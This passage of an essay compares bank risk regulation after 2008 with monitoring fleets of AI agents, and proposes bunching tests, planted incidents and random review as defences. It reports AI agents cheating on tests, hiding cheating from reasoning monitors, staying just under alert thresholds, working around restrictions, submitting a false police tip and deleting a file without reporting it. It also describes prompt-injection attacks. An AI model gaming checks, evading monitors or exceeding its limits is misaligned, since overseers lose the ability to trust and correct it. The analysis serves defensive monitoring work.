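JPMorgan Chase's traders knew their limits and had reasons to keep the portfolio growing. An AI agent may have neither the knowledge nor the reasons. No published study appears to show agents clustering just under a monitor's numerical threshold, so the case for expecting it rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Developers and operators select agents for some measured success, such as tasks completed.
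2. Alerts affect the selection, because developers and operators retrain, reconfigure or withdraw agents that set off too many.
3. The agent, or whoever tunes it, can learn roughly where the threshold lies.
4. Success pays most near the threshold.

All four conditions must hold for the same agent and the same statistic. If alerts have no consequences, the agent can cross the threshold freely, and if its success does not depend on the statistic, it has no reason to approach the threshold.

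Suppose a company's AI customer-service agent can offer refunds, and customers rate conversations more highly when the refund is larger. Software alerts a supervisor to any conversation with more than $100 in refunds. If both ratings and alerts influence the agent's behavior, it might settle on refunds of about $95 even where $40 would be fair. The company would then overpay in thousands of conversations without triggering an alert.

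### Selection for measured success

There is good evidence that agents pursue the measure when it differs from what their designers wanted. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 leading models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their rates without cheating, so a developer who chose a model by pass rate would have been selecting partly for cheating. An earlier audit that Kouremetis cites found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs, compared with 37.1% in this study, so a low published rate may reflect how closely the auditors looked.

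Agents also cheat on checks much simpler than a cybersecurity task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The experiments studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work.

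Both studies used checks that an agent either passes or fails. Keeping a measured value just below a threshold takes finer control, which neither study tested.

### Whether anyone acts on the alerts

An alert can shape behaviour only if it has consequences, and sometimes no alert reaches anyone for months. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

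Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026), 72 days after the event. The company told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The tip had gone to spam and no investigator received it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

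The evidence was in the log for those 72 days but had no effect on the model. An agent in that position is under no pressure to stay below a threshold, so the more likely problem is that it crosses one unnoticed.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude's actions on real websites and software. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as given. This supports part of the argument, because the model pushed against a restriction that kept it from succeeding. But the restrictions either allowed an action or forbade it, so there was no numerical threshold for the model to stay just below.

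Anthropic responded by changing its training and suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, so even a discovery that came too late to affect this model can affect later ones.

Telling agents that a check has rejected a piece of work seems to do little by itself. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Nearly all copied a cheat that had been accepted. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

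A label is much weaker than a penalty in training, so these results do not show that alerts never work. They suggest that agents in a fleet would not each need to discover a profitable level of behaviour separately. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

### How close to the line success would lead

An agent rarely has access to its monitor's settings, and some thresholds are hard to infer from experience. In the earlier example of a fleet with 100,000 actions a day, one more flagged action moved the fleet's flag rate by 0.03 standard errors. A single agent barely affects whether that alarm goes off, so it can learn almost nothing from the alarm about how far it can go. A limit on each conversation is much easier to learn, because the same refund gets the same response every time.

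A threshold that adapts to recent data is harder to learn than a fixed one. Suppose the refund monitor's line moves from day to day around an average of $100, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The agent always refunds x dollars, its credit rises in proportion to x, and it gets no credit for a conversation that sets off an alert. Then

expected credit = x × Φ((100 − x)/σ)

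Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the second factor is the chance that the refund stays below that day's line. The table gives the refund that earns the most credit.

| Standard deviation of the line | Best refund | Conversations that set off an alert |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $95 | 0.8% |
| $10 | $84 | 5.6% |
| $25 | $77 | 18% |

Staying just inside the threshold is the best policy only when the threshold is nearly fixed. If the threshold moves a lot, selection favours a refund well below its average, and the agent still sets off an alert in almost a fifth of conversations. Uncertainty about a fixed threshold has the same effect in this calculation as movement in the threshold.

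The result also assumes that a larger refund always earns more credit. If customers are as happy with $40 as with $95, and refunds reduce the agent's credit, it has no reason to go above $40 wherever the threshold is. Likewise, an agent gains nothing by raising many of the statistics in AWS's guidance, such as response time or failed tool calls. Success is more likely to rise with the amount of data an agent reads, the size of its transactions, or the number of tokens it uses for reasoning, so these statistics are worth checking for clustering.

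### Penalties in training

An agent could end up near a threshold by three routes, only one of which requires anything like intent. The most direct is training in which the developer subtracts points whenever the monitor raises an alert. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so if refunds of $95 keep their full reward and refunds of $105 lose it, the agent can learn to offer $95 even if nothing inside it represents a monitor. Armstrong and Brigo's trader needed to know the rule, but an agent can learn to stay within the threshold by trial and error.

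The closest experiment is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They trained a model on coding tasks while a second model read its written reasoning for signs of cheating. Reading the reasoning exposed much more cheating than watching the actions alone. They then penalised the model in training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. A little of this training reduced cheating. With more of it, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

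The monitor in that study judged text, so the result is not an example of an agent keeping a metric below a threshold, but it does show that training against a monitor can improve the monitor's readings more than the behaviour. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. The equivalent for a fleet of agents would be to keep at least one monitor's alerts out of training, so that its readings remain an independent check. The drawback is that the developer cannot use those alerts to train away the bad behaviour.

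### Operators who tune until the alerts stop

A person can move an agent's behavior just inside a monitor's threshold without retraining the agent. Suppose the refund agent usually offers $125, and an operator who is tired of alerts edits its instructions to lower the figure by $10 at a time. The alerts stop at $95, and the operator stops there too, having no reason to go lower. The agent only followed its instructions, and nobody was aiming for refunds of $95.

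Luck can also mislead the operator. Suppose an agent sets off an alert on 20% of days, and the operator keeps the first version that goes a week without one. A version no better than the original has a 0.8⁷, or 21%, chance of doing so. An operator who tries ten such versions has about a 90% chance of finding one that goes a week without an alert. The operator can guard against this by testing the chosen version for a few more weeks before trusting it.

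In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would count as failure. With these instructions, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% across the models. But the cheating that remained was more often of a different kind, so an operator who counted only the original kind would have overestimated the improvement. Four models cheated more when told not to. Chance may explain this, since the study had only one run for each combination of model, task and instructions.

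An operator can stop a monitor's alerts by raising the threshold, much as JPMorgan Chase's new VaR model ended a breach while the positions stayed the same.

### An agent that reasons about being watched

In the remaining route, the agent works out that a monitor exists, forms some idea of what triggers it, and adjusts its behaviour for that reason. This route requires the most from the agent, which must have relevant information, use it correctly, and care more about its task or some other goal than about what the monitor is meant to protect.

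Incident records show little evidence that agents are good at staying just inside a monitor's thresholds. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception, and five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Anthropic similarly concluded that, in incidents during its cybersecurity exercises, Claude's actions were misaligned but it never tried to conceal evidence of them, and in some cases it tried to stop the task.

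This evidence is reassuring about clumsy agents, but it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. Older assessments also lose value as models improve. For example, Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argued that the company's models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, but the argument covered only those models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

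### A test for clustering below the line

A company could look for clustering directly with a bunching test, which economists developed to study how taxpayers respond to thresholds in the tax code. It compares the number of cases just below a threshold with the number expected from the rest of the distribution. If people or agents adjust their behaviour to stay below the threshold, there should be more cases than expected just below it and fewer just above.

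Suppose the company sorts a month of conversations into bands by refund size. It fits a smooth curve to the number of conversations in the bands well away from $100, then uses the curve to predict the number in the bands near $100.

| Refund | Predicted conversations | Actual conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $85 to $90 | 220 | 224 |
| $90 to $95 | 200 | 197 |
| $95 to $100 | 180 | 262 |
| $100 to $105 | 160 | 84 |
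| $105 to $110 | 140 | 137 |

The band just below the line has 82 more conversations than predicted. The size of the bunching is

b = (actual − predicted) / predicted

which is 82/180, or 46%. If conversations are independent, a count of 180 has a standard deviation of about √180, or 13.4, so the excess is about six standard deviations. The band just above the line is short by 76, nearly the same number, which suggests that most of the extra cases would otherwise have been slightly larger refunds.

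Smaller effects take more data to detect, and the company would need about 400 predicted conversations in the band to detect an excess of 10% at two standard deviations. The test can also miss the behaviour if the threshold moves, because the agent then stays further below it and the excess may fall in bands the company used to fit the curve. A smooth distribution is therefore only weak evidence that agents are ignoring the threshold.

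An excess of refunds just below the threshold has several innocent explanations. The company may sell a popular product for $99, so many full refunds are for that amount. The agent may be following instructions that state a $100 limit. Engineers may have set the threshold just above a common value to avoid false alarms, in which case the cluster existed before the threshold did. A fixed spending cap would also leave many refunds right at the cap.

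Language models may also favour particular numbers because people do. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) examined how twelve models chose which offers to accept in bargaining games, then changed what they would earn by refusing. Only one model set its cut-off at the point that paid best. Another model's cut-off matched the typical human one instead, which the paper interprets as "a memorised boundary". An agent could stop at $99 for a similar reason, since $100 limits are common in human writing.

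Raising the threshold to $120 for a random half of the company's agents and leaving it at $100 for the rest would help to separate these explanations. If product prices caused the cluster, it should stay at $95 to $100 in both groups. If training or an operator's adjustments caused it, the cluster in the $120 group should move only after another round of training or tuning against the new threshold. If the agents were using what they knew about the monitor, it should move soon after they learned the new threshold. Reading a random sample of refunds on both sides of the threshold would show whether the ones just below it were fair.

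### Why many agents may never approach a threshold

The bargaining results also suggest that agents are not precise optimisers. One model accepted 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. A model that misses such a simple incentive is unlikely to work out the best distance from an alert threshold. This objection applies mainly to agents that reason about the monitor. It applies less to training or tuning, where repeated selection can produce the behaviour without the agent understanding the incentive.

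Large differences between current models suggest that developers can reduce the tendency to cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tests, which cover 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeat each variant five times. In one test, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

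| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. The rates vary almost eightfold among the three Google models, so a developer's name is a poor guide to any one model's rate. Training is a plausible reason for the differences, but the tracker does not test causes, and the models differ in many other ways.

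A low average rate can also hide a high rate in one scenario. The tracker averages over its 25 scenarios, so a model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests. Any such measurement also depends on how much of the cheating is detected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search its own evaluations for cheating and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases.

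A low cheating rate is still good evidence that a model will usually respect an explicit rule. It is weaker evidence about how the model will act near a monitor's threshold, because an agent can stay just inside one without breaking any rule. A test for cheating would probably count a $95 refund just under the threshold as honest work, even if the fair amount was $40.

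## What regulators added after 2008, and the counterparts for agents

After 2008, regulators kept VaR and added other measures, each aimed at a failure that had cost banks money. Most of these measures have a counterpart for AI agents, but researchers have tried only some of the counterparts.

| Addition for banks | Failure it addresses | Counterpart for agents | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
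| VaR from a crisis year | Data from quiet periods | Testing monitors on recorded incidents | Small experiments |
| Expected shortfall | No account of severity | Severity-weighted statistics | Very little |
| Comparing the risk model with profit and loss | Missing or mismeasured risks | Checking logs against real effects | Analogy with accounting |
| Charges for thin data | Guesses about rarely traded assets | Closer review of rarely used tools | Analogy |
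| Stress and reverse stress tests | Events absent from the data | Searches for inputs that cause disaster | Strong for finding failures, weak for their frequency |
| Nominal and concentration limits | Positions with low measured risk | Caps on what agents spend, send or delete | Software can enforce caps, but their benefit is unmeasured |

The evidence is thin partly because the field is young. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating AI agents, about 80% of them from 2025 and 2026. It classifies 105 as studies of how agents behave in tests and only 14 as studies of whether the evidence stays valid as agents and their surroundings change. One person screened the papers, and the counts do not measure the papers' quality.

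### VaR from a crisis year

In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second VaR to the capital rules, in a package known as Basel 2.5. A bank takes its current positions and calculates a ten-day 99% VaR from twelve consecutive months that would have been bad for them, such as a year within 2007 and 2008. The capital charge is then

max(VaR yesterday, m × average VaR) + max(stressed VaR yesterday, m × average stressed VaR)

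where m is the multiplier and the averages cover sixty days, as before.

The invented trading desk had a ten-day VaR of about $20 million and a charge of about $60 million. If its stressed VaR is $40 million, the charge rises to $180 million. The charge is also steadier. If a new crisis doubles the ordinary VaR, the charge grows by a third, to $240 million, instead of doubling.

Stressed VaR covers only crises that have already happened. A product that did not exist in 2008 has no prices from that year, so the bank has to use the price history of a similar product. UBS made its mistake in choosing a substitute, when it grouped super senior slices with other AAA debt.

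An agent monitor needs to use crisis data differently than a bank does. Adding a bad year to a bank's data raises its VaR, which makes the bank more cautious. But if a monitor's baseline includes a week in which agents leaked files, the monitor will treat leaks as normal. Recorded incidents belong in the monitor's tests, where engineers can replay the logs and check how many incidents it flags and how early.

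Dhodapkar and Pishori did this on a small scale with the runs they had held back. Zhong and colleagues gave several judges examples of past cheating. This improved the weaker judges but made a stronger one worse, so a firm should retest a monitor after giving it examples from an incident. A replay also cannot show what the agent would have done next if the monitor had stopped it.

### Expected shortfall and the dispute over testing it

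A larger reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, followed. The Basel Committee adopted it in January 2016 and published a revised final version in January 2019, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The reform replaces 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall as the basis for capital, again calibrated to a period of stress. It also assumes that a bank needs 10 to 120 days to get out of a position, depending on the position.

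Lowering the level from 99% to 97.5% keeps expected shortfall close to the old VaR figure when results follow a normal distribution (2.34 standard deviations, compared with 2.33). With a much heavier tail (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), 97.5% expected shortfall is 11% higher than 99% VaR, so banks with a greater chance of extreme losses need more capital.

Statisticians then raised an objection about testing. A statistic is "elicitable" if some scoring rule gives a forecaster the best average score for reporting its true value. For a 99% VaR, one such rule gives the forecaster a penalty of 1 point for each dollar the loss falls below the forecast and 99 points for each dollar it exceeds the forecast. The true VaR has the lowest average penalty, so a bank can score two models on the same days and prefer the one with the lower average penalty.

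Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that expected shortfall has no such rule. Two portfolios illustrate why. Portfolio A always loses 10, while portfolio B loses 20 with 1.25% probability and otherwise loses nothing. Both have a 97.5% expected shortfall of 10, because B loses 20 in half of its worst 2.5% of cases and nothing in the other half.

If a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds, the worst 2.5% of cases consist of 0.625% with a loss of 20 and 1.875% with a loss of 10, so expected shortfall is 12.5. A scoring rule that made 10 the best forecast for both A and B would also make it the best forecast for the coin toss, because any forecast's average score there is halfway between its average scores for A and B. The correct forecast for the coin toss is 12.5, so no scoring rule can make the correct expected shortfall the best forecast in all three cases.

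Some people concluded that nobody could backtest expected shortfall, which would be awkward for a capital rule. Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied in 2014 that elicitability matters for ranking models, while a supervisor mostly needs to test one model at a time. One of their tests uses the days on which the loss L exceeded VaR:

Z = [1 / (n(1 − α))] × Σ (L/ES) − 1

For a correct model, Z averages zero. It is positive when large losses are too frequent or too large. Suppose a bank forecasts an expected shortfall of $10 million every day for 250 days. It should have about six exceptions at the 97.5% level. If it has seven, with an average loss of $16 million, the count is close to expected, but Z is 0.79. Z exceeds about 0.7 only 5% of the time for a correct model, so this test would reject the bank's model.

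Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that a rule can score VaR and expected shortfall together, which removes most of the difficulty with ranking. The shortage of data remains, since seven days decided the result above. The Basel Committee uses expected shortfall to set capital but still counts VaR exceptions to test the models. A desk loses permission to use its model if in a year it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%. These limits apply only to the number of exceptions, so a bank can pass the backtest with exceptions of any size.

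Severity-weighted statistics for agents depend on a harm score that someone has to invent. A firm could check the scores by having two reviewers rate the same fifty incidents independently. If one reviewer gives 100 to an incident that the other rates at 10,000, the average over the worst 1% of actions depends mainly on who did the rating. Boston and colleagues came closest to trying this, but they ranked their monitors by severity and did not score individual outcomes.

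### Checking the model against profit and loss

The Fundamental Review also includes a test for risks that a model leaves out. Banks usually value positions with detailed pricing models and calculate risk with simpler ones. Each day a desk values the previous day's positions with both, which gives two profit or loss figures. Over 250 days, the two series should rank the days in nearly the same order and have nearly the same distribution. The Basel standard measures the ranking with Spearman's correlation. A correlation above 0.80 passes, one below 0.70 fails, and one in between requires the bank to hold extra capital. A desk that fails must use the standardised approach, the regulators' fixed formula.

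The test catches only large omissions. If results are normally distributed, a model can miss about a third of the variance and still pass the correlation part of the test, which it fails once it misses about half. The test also works only when prices move, so it would have been little help with UBS's super senior slices while their prices were steady.

A good model can also fail, especially on a well-hedged desk. If a desk's unhedged results have a standard deviation of $10 million and the risk model's errors have a standard deviation of $0.5 million, the model's results match the desk's almost perfectly. If hedging reduces the desk's standard deviation to $0.5 million and the model's errors stay the same, the correlation falls to about 0.69, and the desk fails because it has removed most of its risk. The European Commission accepts that failures "may not necessarily be linked to model deficiencies",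 and would let failing desks keep their models until the end of 2029.

The counterpart for agents is to compare the log with records that the agents do not write. A mail server might show 10,000 messages from agents' accounts on a day when the log shows 9,800. Since each message has an identifier, the firm can find exactly which 200 are missing from the log, without relying on a correlation. It can do the same with database deletions and card payments.

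Accountants have long reconciled ledgers with bank statements in this way, but no published trial appears to measure how often agents' logs differ from outside records. The check would not have helped with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic's log already contained it.

### Charges for thin data

A bank cannot estimate the tail of a price's distribution from a few observations a year. The Basel standard lets a bank model a risk factor, such as one company's borrowing cost, if the bank has at least 100 real prices from the past year, or at least 24 with four or more in every 90-day period. For any other factor, the bank calculates a separate capital charge from a stress scenario.

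These charges turned out larger than regulators had expected. According to the European Commission, banks saw them as a key obstacle to developing internal models. Its relief would lower the minimum to two prices and make the bank assume a longer holding period instead:

holding period = 250 / number of prices, rounded up to the next standard length

Ten prices give 25 days, which rounds up to 40, and five give 50 days, which rounds up to 60. If risk grows with the square root of time, the 60-day figure is about 2.4 times the ten-day figure. A gradual penalty is easier to manage than a sudden one, but two prices contain almost no information about extreme moves.

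A broader British rule, in a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2026), requires banks to identify any risks that their market-risk models do not adequately capture, and to hold capital against them. Under this kind of rule, UBS would have had to look for omissions like its super senior positions, although its staff might still have judged them safe.

A firm could treat rarely used tools with similar caution. After two harmless uses of a tool, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harm is 78%. The bound falls to 12% after 24 harmless uses and 3% after 100. The firm might have a person review every use until the tool has 300 harmless ones, when the bound reaches 1%. MI9's conservative thresholds for new agents apply the same idea, but no experiment has isolated their effect.

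### The rules in December 2026

American banks still calculate their capital from VaR and stressed VaR. On 19 March 2026, the three federal banking agencies proposed a new version of the reform to replace a 2023 proposal that had drawn significant backlash. The revised market-risk rule would apply to every bank with enough trading activity, according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that only one Federal Reserve governor voted against the proposals.

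In the new version, regulators cut the capital impact of the internal-model rules by 59%, according to ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade body (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). The new version had no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes reported that risk teams would struggle to get resources without one (2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

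The European Union has postponed the reform twice and is due to apply it from 1 January 2027. The relief, in a regulation the European Commission adopted on 4 June 2026, would last three years. It would relax the two tests and let banks calculate expected shortfall weekly instead of daily. A bank whose capital requirement rises could multiply it back down to the Basel 2.5 level. If the old rules required €1 billion and the new ones €1.4 billion, the multiplier would be about 0.71. The bank would then measure its risk in the new way without holding more capital.

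One of the measures also multiplies a bank's modelled probability of default by zero for governments that already carry a 0% risk weight under the standardised approach. The Commission wants both approaches to treat these governments the same way. The measure covers only default risk on highly rated governments, but it sets a risk to zero by category, as UBS's AAA label did.

The relief takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects. They have three months to review it, with a possible extension of three more, so the review could last until early December (European Commission, *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*). It was still under way in August, according to the *Opinion on the application of the boundary* (2026) from the European Banking Authority (EBA). Wilkes (2026) reported in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations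 before year-end* that the EBA may propose further changes to the profit-and-loss test before the year ends.

Britain will apply most of its new capital rules from 1 January 2027 and the rules for market-risk models a year later (HM Treasury). Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) attributes the extra year to uncertainty about timing in other countries. The PRA has proposed extending the monitoring-only period for the profit-and-loss test from one year to three, and adjusting its rules for thinly traded risks (MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026)).

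This easing has brought few banks back to their own models. UBS and Bank of Montreal, which already operate under the reform, chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage banks in Europe to use models. Risk managers expect even a more lasting reform to increase their use only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

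Firms that run agents may face the same choice. If proving that a monitor works costs more than the monitor saves, a firm may prefer a fixed rule, such as a ban on certain tools. A fixed rule is cruder, but it leaves the firm less dependent on a model it cannot test.

### Stress tests in both directions

In a stress test, a bank or its supervisor picks a bad scenario and calculates what the bank would lose, without estimating how likely the scenario is. In the first large American exercise, in 2009, supervisors tested 19 banks and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. The Federal Reserve still runs annual tests, and on 30 September 2026 it finalised changes to make them more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile (Federal Reserve, 2026). Greater transparency lets banks and the public check the Federal Reserve's work, but it also helps banks choose positions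 that do well in the test and badly elsewhere.

A reverse stress test begins with the disaster and works back to its causes. British regulators have required them since 2010. For a simple portfolio, the search has an exact answer. Let w be the loss for each 1% fall in each market, and let Σ be the table of how the markets vary together. The most likely set of falls that produces a loss of K is

x = K × Σw / (wᵀΣw)

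For example, a desk might lose $3 million for each 1% fall in shares and $8 million for each 1% fall in corporate bonds. The daily standard deviation is 1% for shares and 0.5% for bonds, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The most likely way for this desk to lose $50 million in a day is for shares to fall 6.8% and bonds 3.7%. Managers can then discuss whether that could happen. The calculated scenario depends on a correlation that may have been estimated from quiet years, and a portfolio with many options requires a computer search instead of a formula.

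Red-teaming is the counterpart for agents. The firm names a disaster, such as a customer database leaving the company, and testers search for inputs that cause it. In a public competition that Zou and colleagues reported on in 2025, people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts made an agent break a policy, for instance by taking an unauthorised financial action. Newer agents may resist attacks better, but the competition showed that searching for failures finds many of them.

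Because the attackers chose their inputs, the success rate of about 3% does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. A firm can still rank the attacks by what they require, much as the formula ranks market falls by likelihood. An attack that needs only text on a public web page deserves attention before one that needs an administrator's password. A search that finds no attack is weaker evidence than one that does, because on the rarest outputs that Parulekar and Liu studied, the search methods often found no triggering input even though some existed.

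### Nominal and concentration limits

A nominal limit doesn't depend on an estimate of probability, so a trader cannot get around it by finding positions with low measured risk. After the crisis, regulators added one for the whole bank, the leverage ratio, which requires tier-1 capital of at least 3% of total exposure, however safe the assets appear. Under this rule, UBS's $50 billion of super senior slices would have required $1.5 billion of capital, compared with very little under the rules of the time. UBS lost far more than that on them, but the requirement would have made a strategy with thin margins much less attractive.

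The drawback of the leverage ratio is that it requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan. A bank close to its limit has a reason to sell the bond and keep the loan, so regulators use the ratio alongside measures of risk. A separate Basel rule limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25% of its tier-1 capital.

A firm can cap what each agent may spend, send or delete. If each of 1,000 agents can delete 50 records a day, a fault in one agent can delete at most 50 records a day, but a shared fault could delete 50,000. A separate cap of 2,000 for the whole fleet would limit the damage from a shared fault. The firm has to enforce the caps in software outside the agents, because Claude often worked around restrictions in the cases Anthropic described. It should also count a sub-agent's actions toward the cap of the agent that created it, or an agent could get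 around its cap by delegating.

Caps interrupt legitimate work, and an agent that stays below its cap every day can still do harm slowly. Caps also treat a trivial deletion the same as an irreversible one. No published study appears to measure how much harm caps prevent in a working fleet. The case for concentration limits, such as a maximum share of agents on one model, rests on simulations like Nagaraj and Lee's and on studies of shared errors.

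### Planted incidents

Supervisors sometimes give several banks the same hypothetical portfolio and compare the risk figures they produce. A firm can similarly test its agent monitor with planted incidents. For example, engineers create a file of invented customers and have a test agent e-mail it to an address the firm controls. They record whether an alert goes off, whether a person opens it, and how long it takes someone to suspend the agent. The last two measurements would expose a problem like the one at JPMorgan Chase, where the alarms worked but managers did not act on them.

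If the monitor catches 54 of 60 planted incidents, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%. The firm can use this rate to estimate how many real incidents the monitor missed. If the monitor caught 18 real incidents, about 20 probably happened. But if real incidents are harder to detect and the monitor catches only half of them, the total is about 36.

This counterpart has some of the best evidence. Boston and colleagues learned from planted errors that their monitors could not tell faulty documents from clean ones. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then had other models judge the records. The best judge had an AUC of 0.87, so it would often have missed sabotage or raised false alarms. Neither experiment took place in live operations, where staff might mistake a real alarm for a drill.

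### Random review

All these methods depend on somebody having thought of the danger. A firm can also choose sessions at random and have people read them closely, whether or not any alert went off. If it reads each session with a probability of 2%, the chance of reading at least one of k bad sessions is

1 − 0.98ᵏ

A reviewer may also fail to recognise a bad session. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of them, 0.98 becomes 0.986.

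| Bad sessions | Chance of finding one, perfect reviewer | Chance of finding one, 70% reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 51% |
| 100 | 87% | 76% |
| 150 | 95% | 88% |

Random review is therefore nearly useless for catching a single catastrophic session, but quite good at finding behavior that recurs across many sessions. With 10,000 sessions a day, a 2% sample is 200 sessions, which would take about four people working full time to read at ten minutes each.

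Reviewers with good guidance on what to read first, such as Hodoscope's suggested order, find problems much faster. But only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of what the alerts miss. If reviewers read a random 200 of 10,000 unflagged sessions and find one bad one, the best estimate is 50 bad sessions that day, though the true number could plausibly be from one to about 275. If ten such days turn up ten bad sessions in total, the range narrows to 24 to 92 a day.

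The reviewers' accuracy, unlike the arithmetic, needs testing, and the firm can measure it by planting incidents in the sample. Random review also covers behaviour that stays just within a threshold. If the refund agent gives 1,000 refunds of $95 in a month, reviewers will read about 20 of them and can judge whether $40 would have been fair.

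## Irreversible actions and the limits of the comparison with banking

After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital against trading losses. This works because a trading loss is financial, so money set aside beforehand can cover it. A firm whose agent has leaked a customer database cannot use a reserve to make the data private again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude from this difference that monitoring cannot control the worst harms agents might cause. Their argument depends on which actions a firm's reviewers can stop and when they can stop them.

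### How agents differ from a bank's models

Nagaraj and Lee contrast agents, whose outputs are actions, with credit models, which produce estimates such as a borrower's chance of default. Someone then uses the estimate to decide whether to lend, which leaves time to notice a mistake. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes a similar distinction between chatbots and agents. A reader can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake may already have changed something outside the conversation.

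The contrast is weaker for VaR than for credit models, because banks use VaR to monitor traders, and a trade is an action too. However, a bank can usually sell what a trader bought, possibly at a loss. Even when UBS held positions it could not easily sell, enough capital would have covered its loss.

Nagaraj and Lee also expect the worst harm to come mainly from attackers, such as people who plant instructions in a web page that an agent reads. Unlike the recessions that hurt banks, attackers look for a firm's weak points and change tactics when an attack fails, so past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones.

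An attack can also worsen several risk factors at once. In an illustrative simulation, attacks hit 3% of sessions. They raised the chance of a financially harmful act at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the share of harm that the firm could recover from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the reach of each act by 2.5. Multiplying the averages, as if these factors were independent, gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The simulation's actual average was $1,775, and attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

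Banks face adaptive opponents too, since a trader can search for positions whose risk the bank underestimates. But a bank can dismiss its traders, while a firm may never learn who attacked its AI agents.

The number of steps an agent takes matters as well. If each step has an independent probability h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful act in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If each step carries a 0.4% chance of a harmful act, the chance of at least one is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24. Under attack, the chance per step is 18%, which gives 91% over 12 steps. At that rate, if a person checked the agent's work after every three steps, there would be a 45% chance of a harmful act before the first check.

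### Why nothing plays the part of capital

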